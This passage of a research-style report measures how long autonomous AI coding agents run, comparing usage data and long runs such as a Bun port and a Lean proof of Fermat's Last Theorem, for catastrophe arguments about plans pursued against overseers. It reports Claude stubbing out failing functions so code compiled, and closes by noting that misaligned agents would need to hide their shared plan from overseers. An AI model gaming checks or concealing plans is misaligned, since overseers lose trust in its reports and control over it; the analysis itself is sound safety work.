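# How long autonomous AI agents actually run, and how fast run length is growing

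## What counts as one run, and which clock measures it

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act, for example by running programs, editing files, searching the web or sending messages. It keeps going until it finishes a task or needs a person. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found in its 2026 usage study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool use on its public interface. The study also mentions systems of several agents that work by themselves for hours.

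Run length matters to some arguments about AI catastrophe, in which an AI system follows one plan for weeks, months or years against the wishes of the people who run it. A plan that exists only in one agent's working memory is lost when that memory ends. It continues only if a successor learns of it through notes or messages, or arrives at the same plan independently. The notes can be misleading, the successor may not share the aim, and human overseers may find what the first agent wrote.

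It matters how long a single agent lasts, but the answer depends on what counts as a single agent and which clock is used. People who build and study agents have made different choices about both, often while using the same words.

### The loop, the context window and the harness

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the agent's working folder and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The software runs the call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a message without requesting another tool call.

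In an example from the developer documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user asks Claude to fix some failing tests. On the first call to the model, Claude requests a test run, which finds three failures. On the second, it requests the contents of two files. On the third, it edits one of them and has the tests run again, and on the fourth it reports that all the tests pass.

Codex keeps no memory on the model's side between these calls. Each request carries the full history, which serves as the agent's working memory and grows with every step. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) logged about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Codex and Claude Code. The median call took in about 119,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) of old history and 875 new tokens, and produced 214.

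An agent's history grows as it works, but every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and exhaust this window. Before that happens, the software usually replaces the history with a shorter version, a step called compaction.

The software around the model is called the harness, or scaffold. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, says the harness includes the control loop, the isolated environment where tools run, the memory store, the logic for retries and recovery, and the management of helper agents. The survey reports a recurring finding that the harness, more than the model, often limits how long a task an agent can complete. A harness can also let work continue after the user disconnects. *Unlocking the Codex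 harness* (Celia Chen, 2026) explains that the web version of Codex stores its progress on a server, so the work continues after the user's browser tab closes and a new session can pick it up.

### From one model call to a project

A *model call* is one request to the model and its reply. A *turn* begins with a human message and lasts until the agent next stops, so the test repair above took one turn and four model calls. Bolin uses "turn" this way, as does Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which defines it as a sequence of command-line interactions bounded by human input. Anthropic's usage study times each turn from when Claude starts working until it finishes, stops to ask a question or is interrupted by the user.

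In Anthropic's own developer documentation, however, a turn is one pass through the loop, so the test repair counts as four turns. GitHub's documentation for its Copilot agent also counts one turn per model call. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, a model call together with its tools took about 28 seconds on average, and the agent's whole response to a human message took 4.3 minutes. At those rates, 200 turns take about an hour and a half if each turn is a model call, and over 14 hours if each is a whole response, excluding the time the human spends reading and typing.

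Not every message in the user's format comes from a person, because harnesses also use that format to send the model automatic reminders and scheduled wake-up signals. According to *TraceDance* (2026), people wrote 74.8% of the messages in this format in a collection of Claude Code sessions, but only 30.8% in sessions with OpenClaw, another agent harness. Anyone who splits an OpenClaw log at every such message will count many short turns where the person saw one long one.

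A *session* is everything logged under one session identifier, including time spent waiting for a person. It is a unit of the interface, and Chen and colleagues stress that it has no fixed relation to the task. A session may contain several complete attempts at a task or none, and one attempt may stretch over several sessions. Anthropic can follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but it cannot reliably link separate requests on its public API into sessions, so it cannot say how long the agents that other companies build on its models keep working.

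The most important unit for a long plan is the *run*, a stretch of agent work towards one goal from start to final stop. This is close to what Chen and colleagues call an episode, one complete attempt at a task that ends in success, failure or a time-out. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page where the testing organisation METR keeps its measurements, uses "run" in nearly the same sense, for one attempt up to a limit on tokens and time. METR makes six runs for each task. In OpenAI's developer guide *Running agents*, a run is a single turn. If the agent has to wait for a person's approval, the run pauses and later resumes. It may also pass from one specialised agent to another.

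Chen and colleagues use "agent" for the policy that picks the next action, which is the model plus the way it is prompted. Any number of running copies can share the same agent. An *agent instance* is one running copy with its own working memory. A *multi-agent project* is the work of several instances on one goal, at the same time or one after another. In Claude Code, the main instance can give a subtask to a helper, called a subagent, and receives only the helper's final answer, without the working history that led to it. A multi-agent project can in principle continue after every instance that began it has stopped.

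| Unit | Extent | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | One request to the model and its reply | "Turn" in the developer documentation of Anthropic and GitHub; "step" in Zhu and colleagues, with its tool calls |
| Turn | From one human message to the agent's next stop | "Request" in Zhu and colleagues; "run" in the guide by OpenAI |
| Session | Everything under one session identifier | "Thread" in Bolin |
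| Run | From the start of work on a goal to the final stop | "Episode" in Chen and colleagues |
| Agent instance | The life of one running copy and its working memory | None settled |
| Multi-agent project | All instances that work on one goal | None settled |

### Five measures of the same week

*Wall-clock time* is all the time that passes during a run, including nights and lunch breaks. *Active time* is the part in which the model is generating text or its tools are running. Zhu and colleagues found that the average session lasted 8.2 hours, but the agent spent 7.6 of those waiting for the human. The model generated text for 16 minutes and the tools ran for a little over 23. The median session lasted only five minutes. A small number of sessions that people left open for days pull the average up, and someone might cite those same sessions as evidence of long runs.

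What counts as active time is also unclear. Tool calls of more than a minute made up 4% of all calls in these logs but 85% of tool time, so agents spend a good deal of their active time waiting for slow commands. Claude Code has a tool that asks the user a question, and the wait for an answer appears to count as tool time. In Codex, an approval request that goes unanswered for an hour pauses the turn for that hour, but timing the turn from start to end includes the pause.

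*Agent-hours* are the total active time of all agents working in parallel. The *longest turn* is the longest stretch between a human message and the agent's next stop. Of the five measures, it is the closest to time without human input.

*Human task length* is the time a skilled person would need to do the agent's task. The agent itself may take much more or much less time. METR's best-known figure, the 50% time horizon, is the human task length at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR says on its website that this figure does not measure how long agents can act autonomously.

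An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. A developer opens a session on Monday at 9:00 to move a company's billing program to a new database, and closes it on Friday at 17:00. She sends occasional instructions and goes home in the evenings. The main agent is active for a total of five hours, during which its subagents do another four hours of work combined. A person would have needed 60 hours to produce the same result.

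| Measure | Value in the invented example |
|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | 104 hours |
| Human task length | 60 hours |
| Agent-hours | 9 hours |
| Active time | 5 hours |
| Longest turn | 40 minutes |

The first figure is 156 times the last, and each correctly answers how long the agent worked. The session lasted 104 hours, most of a week. That is little evidence of persistence, since the agent was idle for 95% of that time and the developer could have read its work or closed the session at any point.

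Another question is whether the 60 hours of billing work were one long task or many short ones. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people (or many copies of a model) could divide them up. The billing work is evidence that the agent can handle a single 60-hour problem if each repair exposes a fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones, but not if the work breaks up into 60 independent repairs.

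Turns can get shorter without agents becoming less independent. Anthropic points out that faster models and parallel subagents both shorten turns for the same amount of work, and that it sells a mode of one model that generates text 2.5 times as fast. If the 40-minute turn had consisted only of text generation, that mode would have cut it to 16 minutes without changing anything the agent did.

### When is it still the same agent?

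Suppose the billing session filled its context window on Thursday at 9:00, after three of the five active hours, and the harness replaced the conversation with a summary. This could count as one agent working from Monday to Friday, or as a first agent that lasted 72 hours and a second that continued from the summary.

Philosophers have begun to argue about whether an AI interlocutor survives an interruption, the transfer of its context, a move to other hardware or a change to the model's parameters, and whether simultaneous runs with separate memories are different agents. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) gathers these questions from work by Chalmers, by Goldstein and Lederman, and by Register. Candidates for the thing that persists include the abstract model, one execution of it, the conversation and the larger scaffold. The paper observes that users feel able to recognise Claude without having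 settled any of these questions.

The way agents work gives some support to both answers about Thursday morning. The model had started every call since Monday from a written history. On Thursday that history was shorter, but the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and the files on disk were the same, so the change looks like one of degree. With Codex, the new history also includes an encrypted item that, by Bolin's account, preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. But according to Anthropic's documentation, compaction may lose specific instructions from early in a session, which could make a plan that depends on them fail. A fresh copy has even less to work from, since it gets only the notes its predecessor wrote. Both Codex and Claude Code also let a user fork a conversation into two branches with the same past, which makes it awkward to call either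 branch the original.

Measuring duration requires only a convention, and two are useful. Under the **strict reading**, an instance lasts as long as one model works from one unbroken history. A pause does not end it, even overnight, provided that the harness restores the full history. Compaction, a restart from notes or a change of model does end it. After a fork, each branch counts as a separate instance. Small trims to the history must not count as breaks, however. Zhu and colleagues found that at 31% of the steps that began with a human message, Codex sent the model a shorter history than before, nearly always shorter by less than 64,000 tokens. They detected a true compaction in only 9.7% of sessions, so the two readings usually give the same duration within a single session. They differ in long sessions and in work that continues from one session to the next.

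On the **loose reading**, a run lasts as long as someone or something carries on the same goal, whether through summaries, notes or a chain of fresh copies. By this measure, the billing agent ran for the full 104 hours. Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish work that fits inside one context window, work that a harness carries beyond it, and knowledge that persists across separate tasks. They call an agent coherent if its actions stay consistent with a single evolving picture of the goal and the plan, without silent drift or forgotten commitments. This condition limits what the loose reading can count as one run. A chain of copies of any length would fail it if the copies shared an instruction file but undid one another's work.

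Which definition of a run a catastrophe argument needs depends on where it assumes the dangerous aim is stored. If the aim arises during one conversation and exists nowhere else, the strict lifetime is the relevant limit, and any compaction or restart could disrupt the plan. If training has put the aim into the weights, every new copy starts with it, and when an instance ends, only the unrecorded details of the plan are lost.

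## Usage records of how long coding agents work between human messages

A coding agent typically works for about a minute after a human message before stopping. Four sets of usage records give similar figures for this, although they cover different products, users and months. Their figures for the longest turns differ much more, and those turns matter more for a plan that has to continue without anyone's help.

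### Four records of turn length

In a February 2026 study, Anthropic timed turns across all interactive use of Claude Code, where a person exchanges messages with the agent. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and the median had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. The 99.9th percentile, the duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat from mid-January.

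Jellyfish Research, part of a company that sells analytics on engineering teams' work, has data on Claude Code up to late April 2026. It reports a median turn length of one minute, a 95th percentile of 8 minutes, a 99th of 27 and a 99.9th of 94. One of its charts labels these figures as session durations, but its method measures turns. The formula cannot give a value below one minute because it counts a turn that starts and ends within the same minute as a full minute, so the median is compatible with Anthropic's figure of 45 seconds.

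The TraceLab logs cover the daily work of Zhu and colleagues, a small group of heavy users, starting in September 2025. The project's website, SyFI TraceLab, gives a median of 26 seconds from a user's message to the agent's final response, and a 99th percentile of 37 minutes. Their paper gave older figures of 38 seconds and 44 minutes, so the results are still changing as the collection changes.

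The largest dataset comes from *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 95.1 million turns by 3.2 million users of GitHub Copilot in the United States in the first week of June 2026. The median turn took 63 seconds and the 90th percentile was 6.5 minutes. The paper plots these as distributions over sessions, so they may describe each session's average turn rather than individual turns.

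| Source | Users and period | Median | 90th percentile | 95th | 99th | 99.9th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All interactive Claude Code use, September 2025 to early 2026 | 45 s | – | – | – | under 25 min, rising to over 45 min |
| Jellyfish Research | Claude Code in client companies, to April 2026 | 1 min | – | 8 min | 27 min | 94 min |
| SyFI TraceLab | One research project's use of Claude Code and Codex, from September 2025 | 26 s | 5.5 min | – | 37 min | – |
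| Liu and colleagues | US users of GitHub Copilot, June 2026 | 63 s | 6.5 min | – | – | – |

Anthropic's 45 minutes in January and Jellyfish's 94 minutes in spring do not form a trend, even though the second figure is about twice the first. Jellyfish's figure comes from a different population, mostly people at work in companies that track their engineers' output, and it includes idle gaps within a turn.

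In the Copilot data, turns lasted 6.6 minutes on average, slightly longer than the 90th percentile. The longest tenth must therefore have averaged at least 44 minutes and used at least two thirds of all turn time. The agent was probably waiting for some of that time, since Liu and colleagues found that a few long-running or stalled commands account for a disproportionate share of the time spent running tools.

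On the TraceLab website, the 99th-percentile session spans about 175 hours, just over a week. As in the paper's averages, most session time is spent waiting for the human. The share is 91.6%, or 64.3% if each wait is capped at an hour. In 99% of sessions, the model generated text for at most 3.5 hours in total, and tools ran for at most 7.7 hours. Similarly, in Copilot sessions with more than one turn, the user was idle for a median of 80% of the time.

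None of these records gives the longest turn. A percentile puts no upper limit on the turns above it, and in the Copilot sample one turn in a thousand would come to 95,000 turns in a week. Developers and users have reported individual runs that lasted for days.

### Why the median stays flat while the tail grows

Among 10,000 turns, the ten longest lie above the 99.9th percentile. If eleven of them become hour-long jobs, that percentile rises to an hour or more and the median hardly changes. A small group of ambitious users can therefore double the 99.9th percentile while most people keep asking for small edits.

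Anthropic expects the median to stay flat while the product grows fast, because new users give Claude less freedom. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned these approvals off completely in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. A steady flow of new users could therefore keep the median flat even if experienced users' turns were getting longer.

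Agents also take more actions per prompt when the user knows more about the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It counts actions per prompt and gives no new turn durations. An average prompt led to about 10 actions, and some led to over 100. Prompts led to about five actions when the user appeared to be a novice at the task and 12 when the user appeared to be an expert. Most of that gap seems to reflect what the two groups ask for. Among comparable sessions, each step up the five-point expertise scale came with 9% more actions per prompt, or about 40% more from novice to expert.

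Faster models and parallel subagents shorten turns, as the previous section described, but a faster model does not shorten all turns equally. In the TraceLab figures, the median request involves 18.5 seconds of text generation and 0.3 seconds of tool use. At the 99th percentile, generation reaches 13 minutes and tool use reaches 27 minutes. A model that generates text twice as fast would nearly halve a typical short turn, but it would not shorten a half-hour test run.

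People may also be assigning larger jobs. Anthropic's June study found that the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% over seven months. The share spent operating software, such as deploying it or running data pipelines, rose from 14% to 21%. The estimated market value of the average session's work rose 27%, although that figure depends on freelance prices estimated by a model.

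All these influences affect the published percentiles at once, and Anthropic says it cannot measure them separately. That also makes the decline after mid-January hard to explain. Anthropic notes that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and it suspects that people had gone back from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. Copilot usage indirectly lends some support to the holiday explanation. Sessions there averaged 22 to 28 model calls on weekdays and 27 to 33 at weekends, and Liu and colleagues suggest that developers take on more ambitious tasks when nobody interrupts them. If so, the holidays partly explain the peak in early January.

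Copilot does not seem to have changed much in the following months. Liu and colleagues report that their results stayed consistent from January to June 2026, but they don't publish turn durations over time, which would show any gradual change in the longest turns.

### What fills the longest turns

Jellyfish looked at a small sample of its longest runs. One agent had been running for more than three hours because it was waiting for a CI/CD process, which automatically builds and tests new code, to finish. Another, which Jellyfish describes as acting "almost as a 'bot'", ran a scheduled check every ten minutes and produced no output.

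The company also examined 341 of its longest sessions that added features to software. It says work on user interfaces and data pipelines ran long mainly because of idle waits for test suites and data jobs. Work on login and access control had the lowest share of idle time. The company based these explanations on the text of code changes, so they are informed guesses about what the agent was doing.

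Waiting is also prominent in the TraceLab logs, where tools account for 61% of the time between a user's message and the final response. The project's SyFI TraceLab page on tool delays covers 599 hours of Codex tool calls. Of these, 429 hours went to a single tool that Codex uses to send input to a running program or to wait for it. About 22% of the 599 hours passed outside the commands themselves. Codex spent at most this much time waiting for a person's approval, since the figure also includes start-up and scheduling delays.

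A three-hour wait for test results counts towards an instance's lifetime on the strict reading, but the agent may make only a handful of decisions in that time. Such a turn is evidence that the software stayed up, but only weak evidence that the model can keep pursuing a goal through hundreds of choices.

Other long turns come from repeated failure. Liu and colleagues found that 9.1% of Copilot turns contained extended debugging or retry sequences, typically with 36 model calls. In the example they chart, a command fails and the agent cycles through edits, builds and error reports, making 36 model calls and 35 tool calls in all. A more capable model might have finished the same job in a tenth of the steps.

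In Jellyfish's data, the longest turns produced more commits (saved code changes) per turn than short ones, but probably fewer per minute. Turns above the 99.9th percentile in length produced 0.404 commits each, about 20 times the 0.020 for turns below the 90th percentile. But they lasted at least 94 minutes, while the typical short turn lasted about one. Jellyfish concludes that long-running agents are more productive. The company sells this kind of measurement to engineering managers, and its customers have reasons to want agents to look productive.

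### Why turns stop

Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 human interruptions by cause. When Claude stopped by itself, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). Other reasons included gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarifying a vague request (13%), lacking credentials or access (12%), and seeking approval before acting (11%).

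People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Other reasons included that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), that they had enough help to carry on alone (7%), that they wanted to take the next step themselves (7%), and that they had changed their request (5%).

New users interrupt Claude in about 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. Claude asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and the difference widens on harder work. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic interprets this as some awareness by Claude of its own uncertainty, but cautions that Claude may ask at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as a planning mode may affect the count.

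Nearly a quarter of the agent's own stops are requests for access or approval, which a user could often grant in advance. These turns would have lasted longer with the same model under different settings. Stops to ask which approach to take are harder to remove, because an agent that picks the wrong one may spend an hour on unwanted work.

People may also supervise a turn without sending messages. Experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt more often, which suggests that many are watching the screen. Jellyfish reports low supervision, meaning that a person was active for at most 30% of the time, in 83% of its longest turns. This figure is difficult to interpret because, by Jellyfish's definition, a turn should contain no human activity.

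### Could the models handle more than people give them?

Anthropic concludes from its data that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. If that is right, run length could grow quickly without better models if people changed their habits or settings.

The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose smoothly between September and January. Anthropic argues that if model ability alone had limited turn length, each new release should have produced a jump. The steady rise fits better with growing trust among heavy users, more ambitious tasks and gradual product improvements.

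However, the curve would blur a sudden jump, because it is a seven-day rolling average over all users and people do not all switch to a new model on the day it appears. Users also need time to find out what a new model can do, so a real gain in ability could show up as a gradual rise.

Jellyfish separated the turns by model and found a jump. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 99.9th percentile of turn length stayed around 70 to 100 minutes. Opus 4.7 started lower in mid-March, climbed above 150 minutes while the first users were trying it out, and settled near 90 minutes by late April. Jellyfish concludes that the new model extends how long agents can run, but 90 minutes is well within the old model's range. The spike may have come from enthusiasts who gave the new model their biggest jobs. The daily 99.9th percentile also depends on very few turns.

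Anthropic's other evidence comes from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Claude sorted the tasks by difficulty and judged whether each had succeeded, and staff at an AI company are not typical users. One would also expect these figures if users' trust grew as fast as the models improved, in which case little of the models' capacity was going unused.

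Anthropic also cites METR's 50% time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 alongside a 99.9th-percentile turn of about 42 minutes. The first figure measures how long tasks take humans and the second measures how long the agent runs, so the gap between them doesn't measure the size of the overhang, and Anthropic warns against comparing them directly. Jellyfish misses this distinction when it uses METR's trend to predict that agents will be able to run for four hours by the end of 2026.

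A comparison between products gives better evidence that how much freedom a model gets depends on more than the model. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat and Cowork products, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post contained a single human prompt. Claude Code sessions more often use the strongest models, but that does not explain the whole difference, because even among conversations served by the Sonnet models, those in Claude Code scored 0.26 points higher on a five-point scale of autonomy. The product may not be the cause, since people who want to delegate may prefer Claude Code.

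Usage records don't show what would have happened if people had let their agents continue. Users hand over the jobs they expect to go well and step in when a job goes badly, so the long turns in the data overrepresent jobs that go well. Models could plausibly handle longer turns than they do now, since many stops are due to permissions, but these records don't show whether they could handle turns twice as long or fifty times as long.

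### Agents with nobody at the keyboard

Anthropic's turn durations cover only interactive sessions, not headless runs, in which a script starts the agent and no person is at the terminal. Anthropic reported in its June study, which has the same restriction, that non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity. Jellyfish did not separate interactive from headless runs because its telemetry has no direct field for this, so some of its longest turns may be headless.

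Scheduled agents, which the harness wakes without a human message, are even harder to fit into these statistics. An agent that wakes every ten minutes to check a mailbox may work for only a few seconds each time. Its turns would be shorter than the median coding turn, but it could have been running for months if the time between wake-ups counts.

Anthropic's data includes such agents. The tool calls on its public interface that Claude rated as most autonomous included routine system health checks, with an average score of 8.0 out of 10, and monitoring email for urgent business messages, with 7.5. Anthropic cannot link these calls into sessions, so it is unknown how long these agents run, even though they are the most likely to run for a long time without a person.

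OpenAI's study of Codex use, *How agents are transforming work* (June 2026), measures task length by how long a person would take, not how long Codex runs. It reports that in May 2026 more than 70% of users gave Codex a task that a model estimated would take a person over an hour. Vaughan (2026), in *OpenAI Shift to Agentic AI*, notes that the study does not report how accurate the estimates are.

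*Agentic AI Turns Work Into Delegation* (Buteau) reports actual run times, but only as totals per person. The median OpenAI employee had 2.5 hours of Codex activity on 11 June 2026, and the 99th percentile was 71 hours in a day. These are agent-hours, since at least three agents must work at the same time to fit 71 hours into one day. During the study week, 28.6% of OpenAI staff had five or more agents running at once. If five agents shared the 71 hours equally, each would have worked for about 14 hours, and the total would be the same whether each worked in one unbroken turn or in several hundred short ones.

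## The longest runs that developers and users report

A typical turn lasts about a minute, but developers and users have described agent work lasting from seven hours to 11 days. Most of these accounts give little beyond the duration. The two longest projects are a port of the program Bun and a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic staff have published logs for both, so readers can check what the 11 days consisted of.

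### Seven hours and thirty hours in 2025

In May 2025, the online retailer Rakuten tried the new model Claude Opus 4 on an open-source refactor (a restructuring of existing code). Anthropic's announcement of the model, *Claude 4*, says the run lasted seven hours, while VentureBeat's *Anthropic Claude Opus 4 can code for 7 hours straight* says nearly seven. In September, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* reported that Sonnet 4.5 had maintained focus on complex tasks for more than 30 hours.

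Edwards (2025), in *Anthropic says its new AI model “maintained focus” for 30 hours*, noted that the company gave no specific details about those tasks, but other reporters got some. Fortune's *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes 30 hours of work on an entire application with minimal oversight. Another article, *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5 in latest bid for AI agents*, adds that the agent wrote about 11,000 lines of code, or six a minute, and stopped only when it had completed the task.

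If so, the size of the job determined the length of Rakuten's run, and nobody learned whether Opus 4 could have worked for much longer or would soon have gone wrong. Fortune nevertheless wrote that the model could operate autonomously for "only seven hours", treating one customer's run as the model's limit.

The head of iGent AI, a customer, said that Claude Sonnet 4.5 handles more than 30 hours of autonomous coding. Crouse (2025) quotes the statement in *Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 Can Code Autonomously for 30+ Hours*, but it comes from Anthropic's own announcement, so it isn't independent evidence for the later figure.

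### The port of Bun

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, consisted of about 535,000 lines of Zig, a programming language that leaves memory management to the programmer. Memory management mistakes kept causing crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner, who wrote the original Bun, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes. The work took place from 3 to 14 May 2026, and Sumner published the account in July. He now works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

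He ran about 50 workflows. Each was a loop in which one Claude instance wrote a change, at least two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, not the reasoning of the instance that wrote it. At the peak, four workflows ran at once with 16 instances each, for a total of 64.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* breaks the project into stages, including about two days for writing the code and 12 hours for fixing compiler errors. At most four workflows ran at a time, so the average workflow lasted at most about 21 hours.

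The run required a good deal of work from Sumner. He first spent three hours discussing with Claude how to translate patterns from Zig into Rust, then tested the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. He spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and having Claude edit the loops when something went wrong. About two minutes into the full translation, the instances began to disrupt each other's work with shared version-control commands, so he forbade them. Later, when he wanted the code to compile, Claude replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. It stopped doing this a few hours after he changed a prompt. The machine also ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

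Sumner writes that the software kept 64 Claudes running for 11 days, but his hourly log of commits suggests that the work was much less even. The log begins at 7:00 on 4 May and ends shortly after midnight on 14 May. It shows at least one commit in 207 of those 234 hours, and the longest gap, on the evening of 9 May, was between four and six hours. But 3,806 of the 6,502 commits date from 6 May, and only 55 from 10 May. Agents can spend hours on tests without committing anything, so the log doesn't show how many were working in any given hour, but it is hard to reconcile with all 64 being busy throughout.

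The result passed Bun's entire test suite on every platform, and Sumner merged just over a million new lines into the main version. He later counted 19 regressions, all since fixed. At list prices, the model use would have cost about $165,000, and he estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. This is slow because proofs written for people skip obvious steps and build on centuries of earlier results, most of which nobody has formalized. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a community effort to formalize the theorem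 since 2024. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that his grant is £1 million over five years.

Claude's first attempts failed. Anthropic reports that the agents had some early success but quickly lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab, a Columbia University lab whose members helped build the platform Anthropic used next, adds that the agents duplicated work. Neither account gives the number or length of these attempts. Excluding generated boilerplate, about 7% of the final proof's lines, or over 700,000, came from these early attempts, so the 11-day figure leaves out some of the work.

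The platform, Prove2Me, organizes a project into "cards". Each card holds a theorem statement and, once someone has supplied it, a proof. The cards form a graph in which each theorem points to the ones below it that its proof relies on. An agent can prove a card by assuming the cards below it are true, and leave those for others to prove. The platform marks a card as proved once it and everything below it have proofs. An agent with no memory of the project can therefore look up what is still open and pick something to do. Anthropic says the graph was particularly helpful against memory degradation.

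The platform probably mattered a great deal, but nobody has published a comparison in which only the platform changed. The Next Web attributes the whole difference to the platform, with "same agents, same weights" before and after. But Anthropic does not say that the failed attempts used the same model, and it describes the harness as new too.

The successful run began in the early hours of 7 August 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* traces its progress day by day:

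| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| 7 August | The agents start work, and the statement of the theorem goes to the top of the graph |
| 8 August | About 2,100 theorems proved |
| 11 August | The agents finish the part of the argument due to Barry Mazur |
| 12 August | More than 10,000 theorems proved |
| 14 August | The central step of Ken Ribet's argument proved |
| 17 August, 22:00 | The last open statement proved, and the rest of the graph closes within seconds |

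The whole run took at most 262 hours. Dozens of agents worked in parallel and wrote about six billion tokens, using an internal research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. The final proof contains 29,511 theorems and 13 million lines of code. The agents proved theorems about twice as fast after 12 August as before it. This is a crude measure because theorems differ in difficulty, but it gives no sign that progress faltered as the project went on.

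The agents overestimated how long their own work would take. On the morning of 11 August, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of Mazur's argument would take one to three weeks, and they finished it that evening. On 16 August, one agent took two hours and 16 minutes to complete a step that another had estimated would take weeks.

The agents also made mistakes, which other agents often caught. Agents other than a statement's author usually checked whether it was true before anyone worked on it. On the last morning, an agent admitted that it had approved a false lemma because it had reasoned through a case instead of computing it. Another agent had found a counterexample before anyone tried to prove the lemma.

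People wrote no mathematics and no Lean code apart from the one-line statement of the goal. They sometimes offered encouragement or commented on priorities, as when Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher behind the project, asked for one theorem "to be done soon". Anthropic quotes two remarks as examples and gives no total, although The Next Web says that human input was two sentences. At least one human reviewer also made a mathematical observation about which of Mazur's arguments the agents had followed. An agent took up this observation about five hours after that part of the proof was complete, so the observation cannot have guided the agents' work on that part.

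Without the times of these messages, nobody outside the company can tell whether the agents' longest stretch of work without human input lasted an afternoon or most of a week.

This run's result is better supported than any other described here. In the two days after the run, the team recompiled all the theorems outside the platform, then built them as a single project. The team later ran two checking programs from outside Anthropic on the released files. Buzzard compiled the code and looked for signs that the agents had exploited a flaw in Lean. The Next Web reports that he considers such an exploit extremely unlikely.

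Buzzard also said that the formalization "adds nothing" to the mathematics, because it follows the early literature on the proof. The agents therefore had a published proof to follow. A computer could also check each step, and few long projects offer either advantage.

Anthropic describes a smaller success with the same platform, in which agents running on three personal Claude subscriptions formalized another well-known result, Vinogradov's three primes theorem, in three days. That makes it less likely that the Fermat run was a fluke, although both runs formalized known mathematics.

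### Was the Fermat project one run?

On the strict reading, an instance lasts only as long as one model works from one unbroken history, and the Fermat project involved at least dozens of instances. They learned at different times that the proof was complete. One agent read the theorem's new status within a minute of completion, while another still listed the theorem as open after three minutes.

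The individual agents probably did not keep unbroken histories either. If there were as many as 100 of them, each wrote 60 million tokens on average, enough to fill a million-token context window 60 times. A harness may drop old reasoning from the history, so the window may have filled fewer times, but the average agent can have kept only a small part of its output in context.

One remark hints at some continuity within a single agent. The agent that closed a step in two hours on Sunday 16 August explained that the hard part was already in a proof it had written "on Friday", at least two days earlier. The agent may have had that proof in its working memory, or it may have found it in notes or on the platform under its own working name. Anthropic doesn't say which, and it doesn't report how long any single instance lasted.

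On the loose reading, the project was one run of just under 11 days. The goal was fixed from the first day, and all 29,511 theorems served it. The project also seems to meet Chen and colleagues' condition for coherence, which is that the actions stay consistent with one evolving picture of the goal and the plan. The agents corrected each other without undoing each other's work.

The agents did duplicate some work, however. In an assessment that Anthropic requested two weeks later, Claude found that roughly two in five theorem statements in the proof files matched a statement in another file word for word. The agents had declared one basic lemma separately in more than 300 files. An agent proving its card in isolation did not need to know what the others had already written.

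The Bun port also fails the strict test, since its writers and reviewers worked in separate context windows. It passes the loose one, but its agents depended on Sumner, which matters for arguments about catastrophe. Although they had a porting guide and a test suite, he decided when each stage was over and what came next. If he had lost interest in the first week, the project would presumably have ended. The Fermat agents could find their next task without someone in his role, because the plan was on the platform.

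The Anthropic team could also read that platform, so they could follow the plan as it developed. Agents with a goal their overseers would reject would need a shared record about as good as this one, and they would have to hide it or disguise its purpose.

### Reports from users

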